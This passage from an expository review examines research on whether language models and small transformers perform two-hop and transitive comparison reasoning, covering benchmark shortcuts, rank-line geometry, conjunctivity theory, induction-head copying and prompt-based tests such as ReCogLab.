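When the facts are in the prompt, the answer is often there too, so a model may find it without following the chain. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas, 2024) tested for this by damaging the facts in several ways. The models tested, LLaMA 2 chat (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Flan-T5 XXL (11 billion), are now several generations old. The questions had the same form as chained comparisons, in which A leads to B and B leads to C, though they were not comparisons themselves.

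The questions came from two collections. QASC consists of multiple-choice science questions, each with two supporting facts. Bamboogle consists of two-step questions that a popular search engine got wrong. Mehrafarin and colleagues used Wikipedia to write two facts each for 112 of these questions. Flan-T5's developers had finetuned it on QASC but not on Bamboogle, which came out too late.

On QASC, with both facts and worked examples in the prompt, the larger LLaMA 2 got 90% right and Flan-T5 97%. Shuffling all the words within each fact made little difference. When asked to restore the shuffled sentences, LLaMA 2 managed only 10% and Flan-T5 21%, which suggests they weren't doing so while answering. Deleting the words that the two facts shared, which breaks the chain, lowered the larger LLaMA 2's score by two percentage points and Flan-T5's by seven. Deleting the answer's words from the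 facts lowered the scores by 15 and 14 points. But LLaMA 2 got 55% and Flan-T5 79% with no facts, so QASC can't separate reasoning from prior knowledge.

Bamboogle is a cleaner test because the models had learned few of its answers beforehand. The scores below measure how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one, up to a maximum of 100.

| Facts in the prompt | LLaMA 2 13B | Flan-T5 |
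|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 22 |
| Both, with the deduction spelled out in the examples | 74 | 96 |
| Both, without the deduction | 56 | 94 |
| First fact only, without the deduction | 28 | 37 |
| Second fact only, without the deduction | 10 | 95 |
| Both, with the deduction, words shuffled | 63 | 77 |
| Both, with the deduction, answers turned into gibberish | 49 | 97 |
| Both, with the deduction, gibberish and shuffled | 10 | 59 |

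LLaMA 2 lost 25 points when gibberish replaced the names, dates and numbers that were the answers. It had apparently been relying on clues such as the word "when" at the start of a question, which signals that the answer is a date. Flan-T5 lost no points, and Mehrafarin and colleagues hypothesize that finetuning on questions of this kind may have taught it something like transitive reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the model has learned to copy the answer from the second fact, which it can do as easily with gibberish as with a real name. In the paper's own results, Flan-T5 scored 95 when given only the second fact, with no chain to follow.

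The same control works for facts learned in training. The experimenter trains another copy of the model without one linking fact, say the one about Cal and Dee, and asks whether Bea is older than Dee. If this copy still tends to answer correctly, it isn't getting the answer from the chain.

Finetuned models can also exploit overlapping words. "Ann is older than Cal" repeats all but one word of a sentence the model has learned, while "Cal is older than Ann" looks less familiar if the model has only seen Cal as the older person in a sentence about Dee. Interior pairs avoid this imbalance, because "Bea is older than Dee" and "Dee is older than Bea" each differ by one name from a taught sentence. When the facts are in the prompt, the experimenter should also randomise their order. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes models that solved arithmetic problems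 in a fixed format by treating every operation as if order didn't matter. Their performance collapsed when the premises came in random order.

### When the subject suggests the answer

The question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" is meant to make a model combine two facts, that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, and a model that has often seen her name near "United States" can give the right answer without recalling any year.

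Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning*, built a set of two-hop questions designed to keep models from scoring without making the inference. They searched 4.8 billion documents, kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document, and checked further with Google Search. They also removed questions where a model could guess the middle or final answer, and tested whether models still gave the answer when parts of the question were missing. They tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions.

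Models scored about three times as high on a version that did not filter out the shortcuts, and about 85% of the questions in an older dataset could be answered using shortcuts.

On the filtered questions, the best models combined the two facts about 80% of the time when the middle answer was a country, but about 5% of the time when it was a year. Yang and colleagues found signs of the middle answer inside the models more often on the kinds of question the models did well on. So when the middle answer was a year, the models probably failed to retrieve it in the first step, rather than failing at the second.

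It is less clear why countries are easier, and Yang and colleagues' explanation is speculative. One plausible reason is that a lot of text connects a city or a university with its country, so a model may recall the country as soon as it reads the name. A birth year is one detail among many, and the model may recall it only when asked for it directly.

Newer models do better on similar tests that use different questions. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. He chose the templates so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 17% and Gemini 3 Pro 46%. The last two scores rose to 31% and 60% when the question was followed by filler, a count from 1 to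 300 that gives the model more room to compute without writing any reasoning.

Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it. He counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. He estimated a bit under a 10% chance that this seriously inflated Gemini's score. Many of his questions have a number as the middle answer, so the weakness on years may not be permanent.

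*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off. It excluded chains in which the subject had a direct link to the answer, and used only facts that the model could recall one at a time. The models answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions from memory. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and among sixteen decoy chains, the models answered every two-hop question correctly.

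Yang and colleagues left comparisons out of their test set because it is hard to tell a success from a guess when there are only two possible answers. Invented facts, which Balesni and colleagues used, prevent a model from picking up a direct link between subject and answer in pretraining. But a model can still learn the end-item rule from the invented facts themselves.

### What a sound test of two-hop comparison must control

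- **End items.** Use orders of at least seven items and report interior pairs separately, over several orders with the items placed at random. Show each taught fact equally often.
- **Prior knowledge.** Use invented items, or test real ones in matching, reversed and shuffled orders.
- **Answering habits.** Ask with the names both ways round and with both "older" and "younger". Make half the statements true within each wording, and work out the guessing rate for the questions actually used.
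- **Overlap and direct links.** Repeat the test with one linking fact missing.
- **Missing knowledge.** Check that the model can recall each fact on its own, in the direction the inference needs.

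## Why do some small transformers recover the whole order from neighbouring pairs?

Some small transformers recover the whole order because they learn a score for each item during training and answer by comparing scores. If the scores put every neighbouring pair in the right order, they also put every other pair in the right order. A network's design and training determine how much it relies on scores rather than memorised pairs.

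### Seven images in a fixed order

Geerts and colleagues put seven images of handwritten characters in a random order, A to G, that stayed the same throughout training. An image-recognition network had already turned each image into a list of numbers. The researchers joined the lists for two images into a single token, and the transformer had to output +1 if the first image ranked higher and −1 if it ranked lower. During training, they showed it only pairs of images that were next to each other in the order.

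The transformer had two layers, each with eight parallel attention heads, and lacked the feedforward layers that usually follow attention. The rest of its input was unrelated image pairs with random labels, so it could learn the order only by storing it in its weights. Training took 14,000 steps and no more than ten minutes on one graphics card.

The network beat chance at every distance, but the end-item rule could explain that. The network's internal activations are more informative. The researchers recorded the final-layer activations for all possible pairs and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which they varied most. This direction accounted for about 41% of the variation and separated the pairs whose first image ranked higher from those whose first image ranked lower. The pair G–A lay near one extreme and A–G near the other, with neighbours in the middle and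 the other pairs arranged by distance. A rule that covered only the two end items would not explain why the middle five were sorted this way.

The behaviour recurred in ten runs with different random starting weights. But Geerts and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the answers would change too, so they showed only that the arrangement correlates with the answers.

The design may also have made it easy for the model to learn a score for each image. Without the usual extra arithmetic, the most direct route through the network adds a number computed from the first image to a number computed from the second, which is close to comparing two scores. Still, the researchers report that the main effects also appeared in deeper models and with several other design choices.

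### A line that forms and then fades

Singh used a more ordinary transformer and longer orders of 10, 15 and 20 items. The items were arbitrary tokens, not images. The network had one layer, two attention heads and about 50,000 weights. Singh trained it on every neighbouring pair in both directions and tested it on all the other pairs.

Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights that don't help reduce the loss shrink towards zero. Singh tried several strengths of decay for each order length. The ordered arrangement never formed without decay.

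The network got the taught pairs right almost at once. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose later, while the items' embeddings moved towards a single line. At the best point for 15 items, an item's position along the main direction (the rank line) correlated at 0.96 with its true rank. Singh describes accuracy at this stage as at ceiling, whereas the end-item rule would get only 64% of the unseen pairs right.

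Accuracy was already at its maximum, so it couldn't show a distance effect, where performance is better on items further apart in the order. Singh therefore measured confidence as the difference between the network's raw outputs for the right and wrong answers. Confidence was higher for items further apart in the order, and these items were also further apart along the line.

With further training, accuracy on unseen pairs and the straightness of the line both declined. Singh reports all the main results at the peak. This seriously limits what they show, because finding the peak requires the answers to the pairs that the network is supposed to infer. Someone with only the neighbouring pairs would not know when to stop, since training accuracy is near-perfect before, during and after the peak. The experiment shows that a network can learn the whole order at some point in training, but not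 that it retains the order as training continues.

### Why comparing scores is enough

Suppose a network gives each person one score and calls the person with the higher score older. If s(Ann) > s(Bea) and s(Bea) > s(Cal), then s(Ann) > s(Cal), so the network needs no separate rule for transitivity. The six facts about Ann and the others therefore determine the answers for all fifteen untaught pairs. Of the 32,768 complete sets of answers that fit those facts, such a network can give only the transitive one.

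The distance effect follows from the same arithmetic, because the difference between two distant scores is the sum of the gaps in between.

The facts fix the order of the scores but not their spacing. Here a preference for small weights matters. Following Singh, suppose that every neighbouring pair must differ by at least a margin γ, and that training chooses the scores with the smallest sum of squares:

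minimise s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ², subject to sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ for each pair of neighbours.

The solution follows from an identity that holds for any n numbers:

s₁² + ... + sₙ² = (1/n) × [the sum of (sᵢ − sⱼ)² over all pairs + (s₁ + ... + sₙ)²].

The last term is zero if the scores are centred on zero. In the other term, two items d steps apart must differ by at least dγ, because d gaps lie between them. Making every gap exactly γ minimises all the squared differences at once, and widening any gap would increase some of them. So the best scores are equally spaced around zero. For five items and a margin of 1, they are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their squares add to 10.

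Singh extends this argument from scores to whole embeddings. If the network reads an item's score along one direction, any part of the embedding that points elsewhere adds to the weight penalty without improving an answer. The solution that gives the same answers with the smallest penalty has no such parts, so all the embeddings lie on one line.

Even simpler methods produce an order. In *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026) applied least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, to the task used with people and animals, without building in any assumption about order or transitivity. Applied to single items, the fitted classifier produced ranks in the right order. Subtracting one rank from another gave the choice for any pair, with a distance effect.

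### Are the ends of the line stretched?

In Singh's plots, the middle items are close together and the end items are further out than they would be with equal spacing. The proposed explanation is that each middle item appears in two margin constraints but each end item appears in only one, so the end items can move outwards more easily.

This contradicts the derivation, in which no gap can exceed the margin. Moving the outer two of the five items to −2.5 and 2.5 would raise the sum of squares from 10 to 14.5. The end items already have the largest scores, so moving them outwards raises the sum more than moving any other item by the same amount.

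But the network did not train with a fixed margin. It trained with the usual logarithmic loss, which for a choice between two answers is called the logistic loss. This loss keeps rewarding a wider gap, though by less and less. Write gₖ for the gap between item k and the item above it, and λ for the strength of the weight penalty. The quantity to minimise is now

the sum of log(1 + e^(−gₖ)) over all gaps + (λ/2) × (s₁² + ... + sₙ²).

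At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. Adding up these equations for all the items above gap k gives

1 / (1 + e^(gₖ)) = λ × (the sum of the scores above gap k).

The left side shrinks as the gap widens. The right side is largest in the middle of the order, where all the positive scores lie above the gap, and smallest at the top, where only the end item's score does. So the gaps must widen towards the top and, by symmetry, towards the bottom.

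| Training goal | Five scores | Inner gaps | Outer gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of 1 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic loss, λ = 0.078 | −2.44, −1, 0, 1, 2.44 | 1 | 1.44 |
| Logistic loss, λ = 0.01 | −5.34, −2.47, 0, 2.47, 5.34 | 2.47 | 2.87 |

So we should expect the stretched ends, but because of the loss rather than the number of constraints. The stretching weakens as the penalty λ decreases. The outer gaps are 44% wider than the inner ones at λ = 0.078, but only 16% wider at λ = 0.01. As λ approaches zero, the differences between the gaps vanish relative to their size, and the spacing becomes even, as in the fixed-margin solution.

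### Scores and memorised pairs

Besides giving each item a score, real networks can respond to a particular combination of items, such as Ann with Bea, as a unit. Features that respond to single items are called additive, and features that respond to a combination are called conjunctive. In *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) showed that a single number, the conjunctivity factor α, determines how a broad class of learning models behaves on transitive inference. It is 0 if all the features are additive and 1 if all are conjunctive. According to Cheng and Lippl, an ordinary network with one hidden layer typically has a value between 0 and 0.3.

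As in Cheng and Lippl's analysis of exceptions, the output combines ranks with a memory for taught pairs:

f(j, k) = r(j) − r(k) + t(j, k),

where r is an item's score and t is the memory, which is zero for unseen pairs. Many combinations of scores and memories fit the taught pairs, and a preference for small weights selects the one with the lowest cost,

2/(1 − α) × (sum of squared scores) + 1/α × (sum of squared memories),

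counting each comparison once. If α is small, memories are expensive and the scores do most of the work. If α is close to 1, the scores are expensive and the network mostly memorises.

Cheng and Lippl give the exact scores for squared-error training. If training fits the taught pairs perfectly, the score of item j, counting from the top of n items, is

r(j) = sinh(((n + 1)/2 − j)θ) / [sinh((n + 1)θ/2) − sinh((n − 1)θ/2)], where cosh θ = 1/(1 − α).

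For α = 0, the gaps all equal 1. For larger α, the gaps are wider at the ends, because sinh grows faster the further its argument is from zero. The next table shows the formula's results for our seven people. An output above zero is correct, and a larger output leaves a wider margin for error.

| α | Scores from Ann to Dee (the rest mirror them) | Any taught pair | Cal–Eli | Bea–Fay | Ann–Gus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
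| 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 1.20, 0.62, 0.26, 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.24 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.37, 0.10, 0.02, 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four networks answer the six taught questions identically. With any α below 1, the scores are also in the right order, so a noiseless network would get every question right. But at α = 0.5, the output for Cal and Eli is only a twentieth of the output for a taught pair, and a little noise or a bias left over from pretraining could reverse it. Two-hop comparisons in the middle of the order are the most easily reversed. A model could recall every fact and still do badly on these questions, even though it does no chaining.

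The theory also explains some details that might otherwise be put down to chance or fatigue. At α = 0.15, it predicts fewer errors on a taught pair than on Cal–Eli, which fits the finding by Jensen and colleagues that students did slightly better on adjacent pairs. The network that Geerts and colleagues trained had no clear advantage on taught pairs, as the theory would predict if α were close to 0.

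### Does the theory apply to language models?

Cheng and Lippl tested transitive inference in four pretrained models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 families, with one to four billion parameters. They finetuned the models on orders of nine items, using questions such as whether one invented sports team would beat another. They scored interior pairs separately, and most of the models beat chance on these as well. Fully finetuned models also showed a distance effect on the sports teams.

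In one version, the researchers trained only the final step that turns the model's internal state into an answer, and the model also generalised well. Everything before that step stayed fixed, so the pretrained model must already have represented the two teams separately enough for a simple readout to assign each a score.

LoRA, the less compute-intensive method that Han and McClelland used, gave weaker results than full finetuning, especially on the smallest Llama model. But the LoRA runs made 10 passes through the data, compared with 100 for full finetuning, so the method itself may not be the cause. Cheng and Lippl also found that changing the rank of LoRA's correction did not have the effect the theory predicts for a weight penalty.

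The Chain Rank Task may also have been so hard for language models because each name always kept the same place. A network may score a name differently when it comes first in the question and when it comes second. Training on both directions links the two scores, because it shows each name in both places. If Kennedy always came first, the network learned nothing about how to score Kennedy in second place, which it needs for "Lincoln is better than Kennedy". It could answer only if pretraining had already taught it to score a name the same way in both places. Han and McClelland's models did no better than chance on reversed sentences, which suggests that they didn't score names this way. Repeating the task with both directions in the training set would test this explanation.

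The theory covers only networks whose internal features stay roughly fixed while they learn. Lippl and colleagues found that networks whose features change substantially generalise poorly on this task. Those networks also keep their weights small, but the penalty applies to the hidden weights, and the solution that minimises it is a local encoding that isn't transitive. The poor generalisation is surprising, because learning new features helps with many other tasks.

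Singh's network changed its embeddings substantially and still recovered the order, at least for a while. The later decline may have a related cause. Weight decay penalises every weight in the network, but the derivation of the rank line includes only the embeddings. If memorising the pairs takes smaller weights overall, weight decay could first help to create the line and later weaken it. This is a conjecture, as Singh leaves the dynamics to future work.

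*Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* found networks that generalised perfectly without any built-in transitive structure, though their internal solutions differed. When people had to hold items in working memory, their behaviour was inconsistent with a class of networks that used one of the more intuitive solutions.

### Relations that do not fit on a line

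No set of scores can represent a loop like the football results of Leeds, Arsenal and Chelsea, because Leeds would need a higher score than its own. Other relations are transitive but leave some pairs unconnected. If Ann is an ancestor of Bea, and Dee of Eli, Ann and Dee may not be related. Scores on a single line would still rank one above the other, much as Stromer's participants did with items from unrelated series.

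In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) studied such relations as directed graphs, which are points, called nodes, joined by one-way links. They trained four-layer transformers to predict whether one node can be reached from another. Their main idea extends the rank line to several dimensions. In a k-dimensional grid, each node has k coordinates, and a path leads from u to v exactly when none of v's coordinates is smaller than u's. An ordinary total order is the one-dimensional case.

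The transformers learned two-dimensional grids almost perfectly. With 100 nodes, accuracy was highest for one dimension and much lower for five. In the higher dimensions, a larger model improved accuracy only a little, but a larger graph, which also provides more training examples, improved it considerably.

Separate chains were harder. With ten chains, test accuracy was about 60% for 50 nodes and 80% for 100, but close to 100% for 200 or more. At least two-thirds of the correct answers in the test were "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored at least 67%.

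Roy and Saparov suggest that separate chains have no simple low-dimensional arrangement. But by their own definition, any number of chains fits in two dimensions. Two chains of three, for example, can have these coordinates:

- A (1, 4), B (2, 5), C (3, 6);
- D (4, 1), E (5, 2), F (6, 3).

Both coordinates rise along each chain. Between chains, one coordinate always rises while the other falls, so no path connects them. A solution therefore exists, and the difficulty must be in finding it. Lack of data is a likely reason. Ten chains of five nodes contain only 60 connected pairs that aren't neighbours, and at least 20 of those were in the test set. The success with longer chains supports this explanation.

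Unlike in the other experiments, Roy and Saparov trained on nearly all pairs, including distant ones, and held back only a small sample. Their results show which relations a transformer can complete when it is given most of the answers, which is easier than working out the whole relation from neighbouring pairs.

Pretrained language models may also store different relations in different shapes. Singh examined how Qwen2.5-1.5B represents digits, size adjectives and months. The digits' positions along one of the main directions had a correlation of about 0.81 with their order, while the months' positions reached only 0.41. Singh attributes this to the calendar being a cycle, with December next to January. That is plausible, but with only twelve months a correlation of 0.41 can easily arise by chance, so it is weak evidence for any particular shape. The directions for the three sets were also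 nearly at right angles, so the model didn't seem to use one general scale for all ordered sets.

### From a line to a map

The rank line may be one case of something more general. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, distinguish two ways of storing facts about which items are linked. In associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary labels and a separate matrix W records the links. In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves reflect the structure of the whole graph. In the simplest versions, with Φ(u) for the embedding of u, the network's output for a link from u to v is

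associative: Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v); geometric: Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v).

The associative form has high values only for pairs that appeared together in training, whereas the geometric form can also represent two items as close even if they were never paired in training.

Their test used a graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. The network learned every individual link, and for 75% of the paths it also practised naming the first node on the path to a given endpoint. On the remaining paths, whose links it had seen only one at a time, it reached up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes and with paths of up to ten steps. With associative memory alone, the network would have to trace the path back link by link without writing out the intermediate steps, which the researchers argue it would be very unlikely to learn through training. But in the trained network,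 the two ends of each path had similar embeddings, so it could find the first node by choosing the one with the embedding nearest to the endpoint's.

This arrangement appeared even when the researchers trained only on individual links, so practice on whole paths can't be the cause. The networks also had room for a lookup table, since the same networks stored the links associatively when the researchers froze the embeddings in small versions of the task. The lookup table also formed faster, in about two training steps on a tiny graph, compared with about a hundred for the geometry. Unlike Singh's line, the geometry formed without weight decay in wide networks. Weight decay can therefore encourage this kind of storage but isn't always necessary.

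In a simpler two-layer model, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the geometry to the leading eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes which nodes are linked. For a chain, the first informative eigenvector assigns the nodes numbers that change as little as possible between neighbours without all being equal. For five items, these numbers are proportional to 0.95, 0.59, 0, −0.59 and −0.95, which puts the items in order even though the data only record which items are neighbours.

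Knowing which items are close together doesn't show which end of the order is the top, because the reversed order fits equally well. "Older than" has a direction, so to answer questions about age, a network also has to learn that direction from the comparisons.

The evidence for geometric memory comes from symbolic tasks, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that results on similar reasoning in natural language have been mixed. On their large graphs, the networks also had to be trained on each link in both directions.

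## Does it help to put the comparisons in the prompt?

It usually helps, because the model can read the comparisons when it answers and doesn't have to recall them. Han and McClelland's models were more accurate with the facts in the prompt. But a model can read every fact correctly and still fail to combine them. The small network that learned a whole order from neighbouring pairs had a fixed order that its weights could store. When the pairs were in the prompt instead, a network given the same kind of training learned only to look up the answer.

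### Looking up the matching pair

Geerts and colleagues used the same two-layer design in both experiments. For the in-context version, they picked seven images and put them in a new random order for every training example, so there was no lasting order to store in the weights. The prompt listed each of the six neighbouring pairs both ways round, with a label of +1 or −1 after each. During training, the question was always about one of the listed pairs.

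With our seven people, the network would read "Ann–Bea, +1; Bea–Ann, −1" and so on down to Fay and Gus, and would then have to give the label for, say, Bea–Cal. After about 12,000 of its 40,000 training steps, it abruptly began to do well on neighbouring pairs, even though the order was new each time. It stayed at chance on pairs of middle items that were not neighbours. Adding feedforward layers, which the design lacked, made no difference.

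The network had learned to match and copy, using two kinds of attention head in successive layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the token after it, so the +1 that follows Bea–Cal also encodes which pair came before it. When the question is about Bea–Cal, an induction head in the second layer uses this information to find the +1 and copy it to the output.

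The same circuit is common in language models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how it predicts B when a prompt contains A followed by B, and then A again. The circuit needs two layers because B and the second A share no information until the first layer copies information about A to B's position. According to *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), transformers of various sizes develop this circuit, and it works with any tokens. It therefore suits a task where each prompt has a new order.

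Geerts and colleagues switched off attention heads in the second layer to check that the answers depended on the circuit. They measured each head's induction strength, which is how much more attention it gives to the matching place in the prompt than to the other places on average. Removing a single head usually did little damage, except for one head with low induction strength, whose removal made the network much less accurate. When they kept that head and one other and switched off the remaining six, accuracy depended on the other head's induction strength. The heads that attend to the matching place therefore seem able to replace one another, while the head with low induction strength probably passes on information they all need.

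### Why copying fails in the middle of the order

No pair in the prompt matches Bea–Dee exactly. The closest matches have Bea first or Dee second, and their labels cancel out. The next table shows the sum of the labels of all such partial matches for four questions.

| Question | Pairs in the prompt that match in one position | Labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea–Dee | Bea–Ann, Bea–Cal, Cal–Dee, Eli–Dee | −1, +1, +1, −1 | 0 |
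| Cal–Fay | Cal–Bea, Cal–Dee, Eli–Fay, Gus–Fay | −1, +1, +1, −1 | 0 |
| Ann–Cal | Ann–Bea, Bea–Cal, Dee–Cal | +1, +1, −1 | +1 |
| Ann–Gus | Ann–Bea, Fay–Gus | +1, +1 | +2 |

The total is zero for all six interior pairs, because everyone in the middle is older than one neighbour and younger than the other. Ann and Gus have only one neighbour each, so their labels don't cancel. A network that copied from partial matches would do well on pairs with an end item and guess on the rest, which is what this network did. Geerts and colleagues suggest a slightly different method that also doesn't combine any facts, in which the network may have learned to recognise an end item by its single partner in the prompt.

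The network's internal activations show the same pattern. The main direction of variation in the final layer, which accounted for about 73% of the variation, separated the two possible answers for neighbouring pairs. But neither it nor the second direction separated Dee–Fay from Fay–Dee. In the in-weights network, the main direction arranged all the pairs by distance.

### Two kinds of training that restore the inference

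When Geerts and colleagues added non-adjacent pairs to the training questions, the network could no longer answer all of them by copying. It then learned to compare the middle items too, although this took longer than learning the adjacent pairs and the end items. It could not have memorised the answers, because each prompt had a new order. So a network of this design can make the inference from facts in the prompt, and the earlier network failed because its training never required it. The new network showed no distance effect.

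In the other kind of training, Geerts and colleagues trained the network only on linear regression, the task of finding weights that predict one number from several others. Each prompt gave twelve worked examples that followed the same hidden rule, with a little noise, and the rule changed from one prompt to the next. After 50,000 training steps, they gave the network the ordering prompts without training it further. Like the in-weights network, it answered transitively and did better on distant pairs and end items. Its attention was spread widely, with no sign of an induction circuit.

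Regression helps because an ordering problem becomes a regression problem if the label is the number to predict:

label = u · x₁ + v · x₂.

Here x₁ and x₂ are the lists of numbers for the first and second image, and u and v are the weights that the network must compute from the prompt. The prompt contains each pair in both orders, with opposite labels, so the smallest weights that fit have v = −u. The prediction is then u · x₁ − u · x₂, the difference between two scores. For our seven people, the scores again run from 3 for Ann to −3 for Gus. The prediction for Bea–Dee is 2, which is right because it is positive.

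It is less clear how close a two-layer network gets to this solution. Earlier research cited by Geerts and colleagues found that transformers trained on such regression problems learn to do gradient descent, improving their estimate of the weights in small steps as the prompt passes through the layers. The next table shows how those steps would change the seven people's scores if the estimate starts at zero, the images have nothing in common and the step size is 0.25.

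| Steps | Ann | Bea | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Exact solution | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Eli, Fay and Gus have the matching negative scores. The first step in effect adds up the labels of partial matches, so only the end items get a score. Each further step carries the scores one place inward. If each layer performs one step, a two-layer network would place Bea above Dee but leave Cal, Dee and Eli tied. Geerts and colleagues didn't test whether their network works like this, but that would explain why it did best on end items and distant pairs.

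### ReCogLab: twenty names in scrambled order

Large language models have been trained on far more varied text than these small networks, so we can't tell from their training whether they will copy or combine. Liu, Prior and colleagues (2025), in *ReCogLab*, built a program that generates customised reasoning problems, including comparisons of age, size and weight. For a comparison problem, the program typically builds a chain of first names or everyday objects, writes one sentence for each neighbouring pair, such as "Madyson is older than Lorelai", and adds a yes-or-no question. The experimenter can choose the chain's length and whether the sentences appear in order or shuffled. A new random seed gives new problems, so they can't have been in the models' training data.

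One of the sample problems has twenty people and nineteen sentences in scrambled order. The question is whether Nigel is younger than Lorelai. The answer is no, and it follows from two of the sentences. According to the second, Madyson is older than Lorelai, and according to the thirteenth, she is younger than Nigel. The other seventeen are irrelevant. In a chain this long, the end-item rule would be right on only about 60% of the pairs that the prompt doesn't state.

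Liu and colleagues tested eight models, from the small Gemma 2B to GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, all now several generations old. Accuracy fell as the number of people or objects grew, but it fell less for the more capable models.

A longer chain makes a problem harder because it adds both text and facts that the model may have to combine. Liu and colleagues separated these effects in a different task, where the model had to count the links between two people in a network of friends. Irrelevant text lowered accuracy somewhat, but adding people to the network lowered it much more. Gemini Pro and GPT-4o could still handle networks of up to 70 people as long as the answer needed fewer than six links. Friendships don't put people in order, though, so these limits may not apply to comparisons.

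The order of the sentences also mattered. Nearly all the models did better on comparisons when the sentences followed the chain than when they were shuffled, and even the reverse order was better than shuffling. This may be because neighbouring sentences share a name, which makes the next fact easy to find. But if the sentences run from the oldest person to the youngest, a model can also answer by checking which of the two names appears first. Some of the accuracy lost by shuffling may therefore have come from this shortcut rather than from inference.

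To test the effect of world knowledge, Liu and colleagues asked Gemini Pro to estimate the size and weight of 540 objects. They wrote some problems that agreed with these estimates, some that reversed them, and some that replaced the objects with random strings such as "3Am4O". Models did best on the problems that agreed with the estimates, worse on the random strings, and worst on the reversed problems. Some models scored below 50% on the reversed problems, which is worse than guessing. These models must sometimes have answered from what they learned in training, even though the prompt stated the opposite.

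These results don't isolate latent reasoning, because some of the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, which usually raises accuracy on such problems. Liu and colleagues tested several prompts on 50 trial problems and chose the best one for each model.

### Number lines and circles

Geerts and colleagues tested large models on twenty-item ReCogLab problems without chain of thought, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. In one version, they told the model to imagine all the items on a number line from smallest to largest, and in another they replaced "number line" with "circle". They reasoned that a line supports transitive inference and a circle doesn't, because going far enough round a circle leads back to the start.

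They report that the number line beat the circle in six of seven models. The exception was the smallest, Gemma 1B, which showed a weak effect in the opposite direction. The advantage was largest when the prompt reversed or shuffled the items' real sizes, so that the models could not answer from stored knowledge. Among the Gemma models, the advantage also grew with model size on the reversed problems. The paper is unclear about which seven models these were. Its appendix lists nine, from the Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3 and GPT-5 families, but Gemma 1B is not one of them.

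Geerts and colleagues conclude that the number line activates an ordered representation that the models learned in pretraining. The experiment gives only modest support for this, because they did not examine the large models' internal representations. The circle is also a strange control, because items placed on it "from smallest to largest" still have a smallest and a largest, so the instruction doesn't really describe an intransitive relation. It may simply have been confusing. A useful extra control would be an instruction unrelated to order, such as imagining all the items in a box.

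Russin and colleagues found that 15 of 18 models did worse on distant pairs than on close ones. If models normally used the facts in the prompt to arrange the items in a line, they should do better on distant pairs.

### Seven sentences about birth years

The two-hop test in *Physics of Language Models* requires the model to follow a bridge entity rather than compare ages, but it shows that storage isn't the only obstacle. The prompt contains every fact the model needs, in three sentences such as "Ida was born in the year of 1987" and three such as "Lou was born in the same year as Ida". The model then has to complete "Lou was born in the year of". Without any added text, the sentences total about 100 tokens.

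Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who designed the test, trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one to two trillion tokens. Some were ordinary transformers, and others replaced attention with a running memory of fixed size. The models had to give the year without writing any reasoning.

Every type of model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing. Those transformers reached about 50%, which is what a model would score if it followed the link a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. Their advantage mostly disappeared when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text between the sentences.

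The models could retrieve a single fact from the prompt. In a one-hop version, the prompt gave five people's birth years and asked for one of them, and without background text the models got between 99.1% and 100% right. Their failures must therefore come from the extra hop. Adding three worked examples to the prompt didn't noticeably help, nor did changing the wording or using models that combined attention with a running memory. If anything, the order of the sentences should have made the task easier. Ida's birth year, 1987, comes before the sentence that links her to Lou, so a model could retrieve it as soon as it reads the link.

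Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found similar guessing in Llama 2 7B. Their prompts used invented names. One sentence placed a species in a genus, a later one placed that genus in a family, and the model had to name the species' family. With one chain in the prompt, the model answered correctly. When they added a second, unrelated chain, the probability it gave to the right answer fell by half, and it gave nearly the same probability to the name at the end of the wrong chain, so it was close to guessing between the two.

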